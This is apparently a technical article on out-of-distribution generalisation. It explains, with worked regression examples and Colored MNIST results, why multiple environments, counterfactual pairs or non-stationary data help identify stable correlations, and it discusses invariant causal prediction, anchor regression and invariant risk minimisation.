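# Data for out-of-distribution generalisation: multiple environments, counterfactual examples and non-stationary data

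## Why one shuffled dataset does not show which correlations will last

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accurate prediction on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. A machine-learning model learns correlations between inputs and labels, and some of those correlations hold only under the conditions in which the training data were collected. When the conditions change, predictions that rely on them go wrong. Much of the research on OOD generalisation therefore examines what data a learner would need, beyond one large set of labelled examples, to identify which correlations will last.

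*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an image classifier trained on labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the background predicts the label. The classifier learns, roughly, to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It reaches a low training error this way, but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

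Those usual standards assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every training and test example comes from the same probability distribution and no example carries information about the next. Under that assumption, it makes sense to pick the predictor with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. This is ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected error.

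An environment is a condition under which people collect data (a hospital, a country, a period), with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere, as the green background does. To score a predictor f across environments, Arjovsky and colleagues take its risk R_e(f) in each environment e and keep the worst:

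R_OOD(f) = max over all environments e of R_e(f)

The maximum is taken over every environment under consideration, including unobserved ones, so the result depends heavily on which environments are included. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, illustrate this with animal photographs. If every environment shows animals in their natural habitat, the background always adds information, so a predictor that ignores it is not the best one. If the set includes an environment in complete darkness, every picture taken there is black and no reasonable solution exists. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the problem is hopeless without some restriction on the environments.

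### A regression with one lasting correlation

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a two-variable regression that is small enough to solve by hand. It takes the form of a structural equation model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise:

X1 ← noise of variance s  
Y ← X1 + noise of variance s  
X2 ← Y + noise of variance 1

The noise terms are all independent and Gaussian, with mean zero. The arrows point from cause to effect, so X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2.

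An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others alone. For example, it might replace the third equation with "X2 ← 1,000,000". Each intervention produces a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for X1 and X2, and they let the noise in Y grow or shrink within a finite range. But the average value of Y given its direct causes must stay the same, because otherwise past data would not help predict Y in a new environment. The training data come from two environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20.

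The best linear predictor takes three steps to derive. Start with X1 as a first guess at Y. The guess misses by the noise in Y, which has variance s and which X1 contains no information about. X2 does contain some: the difference X2 − X1 equals the noise in Y plus the noise in X2, with total variance s + 1. The best linear estimate of the missing part is therefore that difference times s/(s + 1), the share of its variance that comes from Y's own noise. Adding this correction to the first guess gives

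predicted Y = X1 + s/(s + 1) · (X2 − X1) = 1/(s + 1) · X1 + s/(s + 1) · X2

The weights depend on s, so they change with the environment. A regression on X1 alone has weight 1 for every value of s. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor fitted at s = 10, before and after an intervention that sets X2 to one million.

| Inputs | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Error at s = 10 | Error with X2 set to 1,000,000 |
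|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | about 830 billion |
| X2 alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | about 910 billion |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

After the intervention, Y is still within a few units of zero because nothing upstream of it has changed, but the predictor that uses both inputs returns a value near 909,000. A larger constant increases the error without limit, so every predictor with a non-zero weight on X2 has an infinite OOD risk. Only the rule "predict X1" has a finite OOD risk.

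ERM will never choose that rule, because its training error is 10, against 0.91 for the one ERM chooses. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments does not help, because it gives the weights for s = 15, about 0.06 and 0.94. The goal is a predictor that is both stable and informative, since always predicting zero is perfectly stable across the two environments but nearly useless. The evidence of stability comes from comparing the columns for s = 10 and s = 20.

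### What shuffling removes

A researcher who keeps the environments separate can run the regression in each and see that the weight on X1 stays at 1 while the other weights change. Pooling and shuffling the data leaves only one set of weights, so the researcher can't make this comparison.

Arjovsky and colleagues remark that shuffling "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". People shuffle data to make the training and test sets alike, as the i.i.d. assumption requires. The paper mentions MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This mixing discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

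A single environment is in an even worse position, and the regression shows exactly why. Take s = 10 and consider a second set of equations, with the causal order reversed:

X2 ← noise of variance 21  
Y ← 0.952 · X2 + noise of variance 0.952  
X1 ← 0.5 · Y + noise of variance 5

The variances and covariances are the same as before, and because all the variables are Gaussian, so is the joint distribution. No test on data from this environment can therefore distinguish the two models, however large the sample. But the models have opposite implications for which correlation will last. Under the reversed equations, X2 is the cause, the weight of 0.952 is the one that lasts, and predictors that use X1 are the ones at risk when someone sets a variable to one million.

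The original equations fit the second environment with a change only in the variance s. The reversed equations need a new slope for Y on X2, 0.976 instead of 0.952. This difference lets an analyst rule out the reversed model, but only by assuming that the slope in the equation for Y did not change between the environments.

In *Causal de Finetti* (2022), Guo, Tóth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They note that with i.i.d. data, even an infinite amount, tests of conditional independence identify causal structure only up to broad classes of equivalent models. They then consider exchangeable data, where the order of the examples is irrelevant but examples from the same group may share something. Suppose that symptoms cause diagnoses, and that each hospital has its own mix of patients and, independently of that, its own diagnostic habits. Once we know a patient's symptoms, the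 symptoms of another patient in the same hospital don't help predict the first patient's diagnosis. But if we know only the first patient's diagnosis, the other patient's diagnosis does help predict the first patient's symptoms, because it carries information about the hospital's mix of patients. This asymmetry reveals the direction of cause and effect, but detecting it requires at least two patients who are known to come from the same hospital, and shuffling removes that information. The theorems cover binary and categorical variables (Guo and colleagues only conjecture the continuous case) and don't handle unobserved common causes. A follow-up, *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), extends the argument from causal structure to the recovery of hidden variables.

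Splitting a shuffled dataset does not recover the information that shuffling removed. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that two random halves follow the same distribution, so every correlation looks equally stable across them. Splitting on a variable produces pieces that differ, but it can also distort the relation one hoped to find. For example, splitting the s = 10 data by the sign of Y replaces the single rule "Y is about X1" with two rules, roughly 0.53 · X1 + 2.6 in one half and 0.53 · X1 − 2.6 in the other. The only lasting correlation in the problem then looks unstable.

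### The claim that i.i.d. examples are never enough

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) make the general claim that OOD generalisation "fundamentally requires" information beyond i.i.d. examples. They name three sources of this information: multiple training environments, counterfactual examples and non-stationary time series. They argue that better regularisers or network architectures cannot replace it. In their example, bird shapes and blue skies predict the label "bird" equally well in a set of photographs. The same images and labels would fit a task of recognising either one, so they cannot show which feature the label should follow.

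Part of the support for this comes from the theory of causation. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe a statistical model as a superficial description, one that holds only while the experimental conditions stay fixed. The number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and without further assumptions the observed distribution of the two numbers is compatible with all three stories. Having three variables does not settle the matter either: a chain in which X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3 implies the same independences as the chain that runs backwards. (The two regression models above are such a pair, with Y in the middle.)

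The causal direction should matter even to someone who only wants predictions. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland sit at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the countries. The distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the physics by which altitude affects temperature. The distribution of altitude given temperature is not stable in this way.

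*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) provides the formal backing. It builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions about a system into three layers. Associational questions concern what one variable indicates about another, interventional questions concern what would happen if somebody changed a variable, and counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. The paper proves that if a structural model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that the answers at a lower layer determine every answer at a higher layer is zero. The result is stronger for the step from association to intervention, since for every model there is another with all the same associations but a different outcome for some intervention.

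One of their examples uses two coin flips, U1 and U2. In the first model, U1 decides whether a patient receives a treatment and U2 decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second model, a patient receives the treatment when the coins match. The patient recovers if U1 is 1, or if the patient is treated while U1 is 0 and U2 is 1. Without intervention, this second case never occurs, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. Both models therefore give each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery probability one quarter. If a doctor treats everybody, half the patients recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

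The OOD risk in the regression is an interventional quantity, the error after somebody changes the equation for X2. The theorem therefore applies, and observations from one environment do not determine this risk by themselves. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that their theorem is not a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of ways to reach causal conclusions from observational data plus assumptions about the model. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say the subject needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Teney and colleagues ask for extra information, but an assumption can sometimes replace it.

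### When one dataset is enough

The clearest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the label given all the inputs does not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for well-specified models, meaning models that can express the true label rule. It proves that maximum likelihood on the training data, which is ERM with a particular loss, is then as good as any algorithm can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood achieves this without a second environment or any test inputs.

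Their bound also makes precise what the training data must cover. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the excess error on the test distribution is at most

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs, which measure how much an example reveals about each parameter of the model. For linear regression with constant noise they boil down to how much the inputs vary in each direction. With a single input of variance 10 in training and 1,000 in testing, the trace is 100, so the learner needs on the order of a hundred times as many examples as it would without the shift. That is expensive but it works, and it works even for test inputs far outside the training range, because the model is assumed to have the right form out there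 as well. If the training inputs do not vary at all in some direction that the test inputs use, I_S has no inverse and the guarantee is gone.

Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood is no longer optimal when the model is misspecified, meaning that the true rule lies outside the model class. In certain worst cases, the best method weights each training example by the ratio of its input's probability density in the test distribution to that in the training distribution. This requires the ratio to be bounded and known.

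The regression example falls outside the exception because setting X2 to a constant changes the distribution of Y given both inputs, and the best weights jump from (0.09, 0.91) to (1, 0). More data would only estimate the wrong weights more precisely. In the cow example, if people would call a cow a cow on any background, the distribution of the label given the whole picture is the same in every environment, so the shift is a covariate shift. The problem there is that the training pictures cover too few combinations of animal and background. If a fifth of the training cows stand somewhere other than a pasture, a flexible enough model with enough pictures should learn from those exceptions that shape decides the label, even without a record of which country each photograph came from. But if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, no number of such pictures can show whether shape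 or background decides the label. Real image collections lie somewhere between these cases, so for them the claim of Teney and colleagues depends partly on how rare the exceptions are.

With other assumptions, an analyst can infer causal direction from a single dataset. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that if Y equals some function of X plus independent noise, then in general no model of that form fits in the opposite direction. An analyst who assumes this form can therefore tell cause from effect. The known exceptions include linear functions with Gaussian noise, which is why the regression could run backwards without any sign of it in the data. Even when the direction is known, prediction still requires the assumption that future changes will not alter Y's own equation.

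### Getting the right answer without the information

A network trained on one shuffled dataset sometimes generalises well to new conditions, even though the data may not have contained enough information to show which correlations would last. The success may come instead from inductive biases, the preferences that every learning algorithm has for some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks have a well-known bias towards simple features, the "simplicity bias" in the title of Teney and colleagues' paper.

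Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with image collages. Each training image has four blocks, one from each of four standard image collections: MNIST digits, house numbers, clothing and small colour photographs. All four blocks predict the label. To find out which blocks a network had used, they built four test sets, each with one informative block and the other three randomised. They trained 32 ordinary networks per experiment, with various popular regularisers, and repeated this five times. Every network relied on the MNIST digit alone and did no better than chance on the other three test sets.

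These networks generalise perfectly if the user cares about the digit and fail completely if the user cares about the photographs, although the training set is the same in both cases. Success would therefore be evidence about how well the bias matches the task, but not about the information in the data. Ye and colleagues make the same point with digits on coloured backgrounds. In their training environments, one digit always has a red background and the other a blue one, and in the remaining environments the colours swap. Without prior knowledge, a learner cannot tell from the training data whether the task is to recognise digits or colours. Having several training environments does not help, because digits and colours are paired the same way in all of them.

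A validation set from the training distribution cannot reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule, because the wrong rule scores well on it. Teney and colleagues propose training a collection of deliberately different networks, then choosing among them using extra information, such as a small set of examples from the new conditions. Their method still needs this information, but only when choosing a model.

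### What each kind of data would add

The distribution of the data differs between environments. In the regression, s changes from 10 to 20, while the average of Y given X1 stays the same. Whoever defines the environments has to justify the assumption that this average does not change. If two hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis, the rule for assigning labels differs between them, and a method that compares the hospitals may discard a useful feature.

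A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ in one controlled respect. The pair is label-preserving if the label stays the same, as when the same cow appears on grass and on sand with only the background changed. It is label-changing if the label differs, as when an editor replaces the cow with a camel and keeps the pasture. In the regression, a label-preserving pair would keep X1 and Y and change X2. The person or program making the edit must label the new example correctly and change nothing else.

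Non-stationary data are ordered in time, and their distribution changes over time, as it would if s drifted from 10 to 20 over a year. Nobody has to create this variation. Some methods assume that the relation between the label and its causes stays constant while other things change. Others let that relation change too, but assume that it changes regularly enough to extrapolate. The dates alone cannot justify either assumption, and usually nobody controlled the process that produced the data, so the analyst has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the subject.

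## Testing which predictors stay the same across recorded environments

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical procedure that compares environments to identify causes of a target variable Y. In a structural equation model, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment as long as the equation for Y doesn't change, even if other variables do. ICP searches for sets of variables given which the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, and uses those sets to infer which variables cause Y.

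### The procedure and its guarantee

ICP needs data from at least two environments on Y and a list of candidate predictors. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, it tests whether one linear regression on that subset fits all the environments. The coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y) must be the same in every environment.

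Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the residuals from each environment with those from all the others, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. If the tests find a difference at significance level α, after correcting for multiple tests, ICP rejects the subset. The slower version fits the regression to all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the one left out.

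At the end, ICP returns the intersection of all the subsets it did not reject, i.e. the variables that appear in every one of them. It takes the intersection because several subsets may pass, and the data can't show which of them is the true set of causes. The guarantee is

P(every returned variable is a direct cause of Y) ≥ 1 − α

The true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so every variable in the intersection is a direct cause. ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests, even if there are thousands, because this guarantee depends only on the test of the true set.

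The test requires the equation for Y to be linear, with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. The noise must also be independent of the causes, which generally rules out a hidden variable that influences both Y and one of its causes. The environments may differ in any other way, and the researcher doesn't need to know which variables changed.

The guarantee covers only false selections, so ICP can miss causes, or select no variables at all, without violating it. In simulations with 100 kinds of random linear model, ICP kept its rate of false selections below the 5% target, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% and more. But ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

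### Four subsets of the running example

In the regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, which violates ICP's assumptions. The example here uses the same three equations but fixes that variance at 1. X1 and the noise in X2 each have variance 1 in environment A and 3 in environment B. The table gives the values each regression would reach with unlimited data.

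| Inputs | Weights in A | Weights in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 4 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.71 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | no |

With no inputs, the residual is Y itself. Its variance equals the variance of X1 plus 1 and doubles between the environments, so the empty set fails. Both sets that contain X2 also fail, because the best weight on X2 depends on how noisy X2 is. Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns X1. ERM would also use X2.

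Now suppose that only the noise in X2 changes, from 1 to 3, while X1 has variance 1 in both environments. The sets containing X2 still fail, but Y now has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes as well as {X1}. The intersection of these two sets is empty, so ICP returns no predictors. The data show that X2 is unreliable, but they are equally compatible with X1 being a cause of Y and with X1 being an effect of Y.

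If only X1 changes, from 1 to 3, the sets {X1} and {X1, X2} pass and the other two fail. The intersection of the passing sets is {X1}, so ICP gets the right answer even though X2's equation never changed.

The causes therefore have to vary in a way that shows up in Y. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on the effects of Y only rules those variables out as causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, a 2018 review, observes that ICP tests only the environments in the data, and that the causes are typically not identifiable without very many environments or specific assumptions about nonlinearity.

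### Gene deletions and school records

Peters and colleagues applied ICP to data that record the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack a single gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The deletions also provided a check, because if ICP identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, deleting A should change the activity of B. To keep the check fair, the researchers divided the strains into three groups and left out the group containing the strain without A when they tested whether A was a cause. They also left out the strain without B, since that deletion is an intervention on the target.

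A prediction counted as correct if deleting gene A moved gene B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of pairs meet this criterion, so random guessing would succeed at that rate. Eight of the pairs ICP selected could be checked against the experiments, and six were correct. The top eight pairs from each of four other methods included one or two correct pairs. Random guessing would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts.

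That is a good result, but eight pairs is a small number, and the success rate depended on the settings. The analysis discarded any gene for which no subset fitted reasonably well. Loosening this requirement produced 21 checkable pairs, of which nine were correct. Also, two of the eight pairs were false positives, although the team's 1% significance level, corrected for the number of deleted genes, should have made even one unlikely. The possible reasons they list include nonlinear effects, hidden variables, deletions that disturbed other parts of the network, and misclassification by the 1% criterion.

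In a second application, they created the environments themselves. They used data on 4,739 American pupils to study what determines whether a pupil later gets a bachelor's degree, and split the pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. This split is safe for ICP because distance from a college comes before the degree, so the label does not influence it. Splitting on the label would distort the relation they hoped to find, as the running example showed. Of the 8,192 subsets of the 13 attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's achievement-test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both are plausible, though there is no experiment to check them against.

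### Where the method breaks

In the original running example, the variance of Y's own noise changes from 10 to 20 between environments. The residuals of the regression on X1 therefore have different variances too, so {X1} fails the test, as do the other three subsets. ICP then makes no claim, which is safe but leaves the user without a predictor, even though the right prediction for Y is X1. Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test for cases where Y's equation changes in only a few of many environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) allows the coefficients in Y's equation to differ between environments, as the risk factors for a disease might differ between countries. It still requires the same noise distribution everywhere, so it would not solve the problem in this example.

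Hidden common causes can make ICP return a wrong answer as well as an empty one. Suppose that X1 causes X2, X2 causes Y, and an unobserved variable influences both X2 and Y. If the environments differ in X1, the set {X2} fails the invariance test, while {X1} and {X1, X2} pass. ICP then returns X1, which is only an indirect cause of Y. Peters and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the variables ICP identifies in such cases are at least indirect causes of Y and never its effects. This guarantee is of some use to a scientist looking for causes, but it is less useful for prediction, because a predictor based on X1 will fail once somebody sets X2 directly.

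The number of subsets doubles with every additional predictor, so 30 predictors give more than a billion. If the empty set passes, the search can stop, since the intersection must be empty. Otherwise the analyst has to reduce the number of subsets. In the yeast study, a preliminary regression method picked ten candidates for each gene, and ICP considered at most three causes at a time, which leaves 176 subsets. The guarantee then also requires that the preliminary step kept every true cause.

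For images, the difficulty is more basic. ICP chooses among the variables it receives, so some of these have to be causes of the label, or at least have a stable relation to it. A pixel at a given position may show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, and no subset of pixels will have the same relation to the label everywhere. Somebody has to construct the useful features from the pixels first. (Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, tries to learn such features during training.)

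ICP also requires recorded environments, but *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) adapts it to time-ordered data without known environments.

### Anchor regression: protection against shifts of limited size

Relying only on the causes is expensive if conditions will change only a little. In environment A above, dropping X2 doubles the error from 0.5 to 1. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. An anchor is a variable that may influence the rest of the system but that nothing in the system influences, such as the location or experimental batch that an example came from. If the anchor simply labels the environment, anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

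average of (residual − mean residual in its environment)² + γ · average of (mean residual in its environment)²

The analyst chooses γ. At γ = 0, differences between the environments' means have no influence. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, it drives the mean residual in every environment to zero where possible, which corresponds to the instrumental variables method in econometrics.

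For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. A shift adds a constant to one or more variables, and its effects then spread through the equations. The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and these shifts can be up to roughly √γ times as large as those in the training data.

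The running example shows the trade-off when the environments differ in the mean of X2. Let all three noise variances be 1, and let one environment add 1 to X2 while the other subtracts 1. The weight on X2 is then 1/(2 + γ), and the weight on X1 is 1 minus that. The table gives the expected squared error when a new environment adds a constant to X2.

| γ | Weights on X1 and X2 | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 10 |
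|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| no limit | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The training data contain shifts of 1, so that column gives the average training error, which is lowest for ordinary least squares (γ = 1). Setting γ = 5 raises the training error from 0.67 to 0.78 but gives the best available predictor against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. Using X1 alone is better only for much larger shifts.

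A hidden common cause does not invalidate this guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, an unobserved variable raises both X and Y, and the true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.7. If X shifts by 1.8, the expected squared error is about 4.7 for ordinary least squares, 5.0 for the true causal coefficient and 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 5. In another example, the hidden variable itself shifts, and the causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. A causal predictor protects against interventions on the inputs, but other kinds of change may occur instead.

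The analyst has to guess how large future shifts will be, and the training environments have to include shifts in the same direction. The penalty also measures only differences in means. In environments A and B from the ICP example, every variable has mean zero and only the variances differ, so the penalty is zero for every predictor. Anchor regression therefore returns the pooled weights, 0.67 and 0.33, for any value of γ, although ICP can identify X1 from the same data.

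### Modelling the unstable predictors as well

ICP uses the unstable predictors only to reject subsets. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models how these predictors behave, so that their variation also provides evidence about the causes. In the model, each predictor's role is either to appear in the equation for Y, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or to depend on Y, with a separate coefficient for each environment. In the running example, X1 has the first role and X2 has the second. The method assigns prior probabilities to the roles and computes how probable each assignment of roles is given the data. It samples assignments to avoid testing every subset.

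In the running example, X1 still has to vary, for the same reason as with ICP. With two or more causes, the method can sometimes succeed even when the environments are identical, but this relies on the extra assumption that the causes are independent of one another.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a different environment helped more than adding data. Three environments with 25 examples each, including one that reversed the sign of every spurious relation, gave better results than two identical environments with 50 each. A harder test had two true causes, eight spurious predictors and four irrelevant ones, with a second step to remove the irrelevant ones. The method recovered exactly the right set in 35% of runs with two environments, 90% with four and 95% with six. The next-best method did so in 3%, 17% and 40%, and regression on the pooled data never did. ICP was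 too slow to include. These simulations used linear Gaussian data close to what the method assumes, so the results probably overstate how well it works in general.

The paper's real data are measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells under 14 experimental perturbations. Zhang and colleagues treated each perturbation as an environment. They took each of ten molecules in turn as the target and compared the selected predictors with a network of known causal links. ICP selected nothing at any significance level from 0.001 to 0.1. For the eight targets with results, the new method found between 39% and 81% of the known causes, and between 20% and 82% of its selections were correct. These results were usually slightly better than those of an earlier Bayesian method.

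They also measured prediction error on a perturbation left out of training, which is the more direct test of OOD generalisation. EILLS, a penalised regression method, had a lower error than the new method for five of the eight targets, although it had found almost none of the known causes for four of those five. For these proteins, selecting more of the known causes did not lead to better predictions under a new perturbation. One possible reason is that the relation between a protein and its causes also changed between perturbations, whereas the method relies on it staying the same.

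## Training a neural network to use features that are stable across environments

ICP selects from given variables, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a neural network to build features from raw inputs, such as pixels. These features should have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM alongside the two-variable regression. Other training methods make a different quantity equal across environments, such as the error, the distribution of the features or the variance of the gradients. A method that equalises the wrong quantity penalises the correct predictor.

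### From the definition to a loss function

IRM divides the network into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The predictor is invariant if one and the same w is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, this means that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every feature value h that the environments share. Only the average of Y has to match, so X1 qualifies as a feature in the regression, although the change in Y's noise made it fail ICP's test.

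Useless features can satisfy this condition too, so IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w  
subject to: w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e

This is a two-level problem because the constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment. Checking a single candidate Φ would require training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, and gradient descent goes through thousands of candidates. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal.

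An obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, works badly. Take the representation (X1, c·X2), where c scales X2, and the classifier w = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. The right value of c is zero. For any other value, the best classifier in the environment with s = 10 is (0.09, 0.91/c), since it undoes the scaling by c. The penalty is 1.7 at c = 1 and exceeds 8,000 at c = 0.01, where the best classifier's second weight is 91. It drops to zero at exactly c = 0, but because it grows without limit as c approaches zero, gradient descent would move away from the right answer.

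The best classifier is the solution to a set of linear equations, and the matrix inversion in that solution causes the problem. The paper avoids the inversion by measuring how much w violates the equations. In the example, this measure is c²s², a smooth function whose only minimum is at c = 0. Up to a constant factor, the measure is the squared norm of the gradient of the risk with respect to w.

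One loophole remains. A network can multiply its features by a tiny number and divide w by the same number. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty shrinks towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. This costs nothing in principle, since Φ can absorb any change that w would have made. They also prove that, for linear predictors, fixing w at the single number 1 is enough. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and the result is the practical method, IRMv1:

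minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions this way would not reduce the error in any of them. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary training error. The paper estimates the squared derivative by multiplying the derivatives from two separate random batches, because squaring a single noisy estimate would overstate it.

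The regression is simple enough to solve completely. For the predictor v1·X1 + v2·X2, the derivative is

2s · (v1² + 2·v1·v2 + 2·v2² − v1 − 2·v2) + 2·v2²

It has to be zero at both s = 10 and s = 20. The last term does not depend on s, so v2 and the bracket must both be zero, which leaves v1 = 1 or v1 = 0. The rule "predict X1" has a total risk of 30 over the two environments and "predict 0" has 60, so IRMv1 should choose X1.

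That solution assumes an infinite λ. With λ = 1,000, the minimum of the loss still has a weight of about 0.23 on X2. With λ = 1,000,000, the weight is about 0.026, so setting X2 to one million would shift the prediction by about 26,000.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the regression, with ten dimensions per variable and three training environments. Some versions added hidden common causes or scrambled the inputs with a rotation. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. The scrambled versions are the most similar to image data, because no single input causes the label in either.

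### Colored MNIST

For the paper's test on images, Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the MNIST digits. They label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip the label at random for 25% of the images. They colour each image red or green according to the final label, but reverse the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The table gives the accuracy of a perfect rule based on each feature alone.

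| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The label noise makes shape a weaker predictor than colour, so a network trained with ERM should rely on colour and score about 85% in training and 10% in the test. Without the noise, a network could reach 100% by recognising digits and would gain little from using colour. The change in colour's agreement with the label, from 80% in one environment to 90% in the other, is the only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable.

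| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 lowered training accuracy by 17 percentage points and raised test accuracy by 50. Its test accuracy was about six points below that of the greyscale control, which receives no colour information. The gap between the control's score and 75% shows how much of IRMv1's shortfall comes from the difficulty of recognising digits.

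The comparison was biased towards IRMv1, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings using accuracy in all the environments, including the test environment, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But at a fixed large λ, the run with the lowest IRMv1 training objective had a notably higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero. Two training environments may therefore contain enough information to rule out colour but not enough to choose IRMv1's settings.

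### A predictor that IRMv1 should reject

IRMv1 checks only whether a single multiplier applied to all predictions is right, whereas full IRM requires the average label at each feature value to be the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues recognised this gap and left open whether it would allow predictors that are not invariant.

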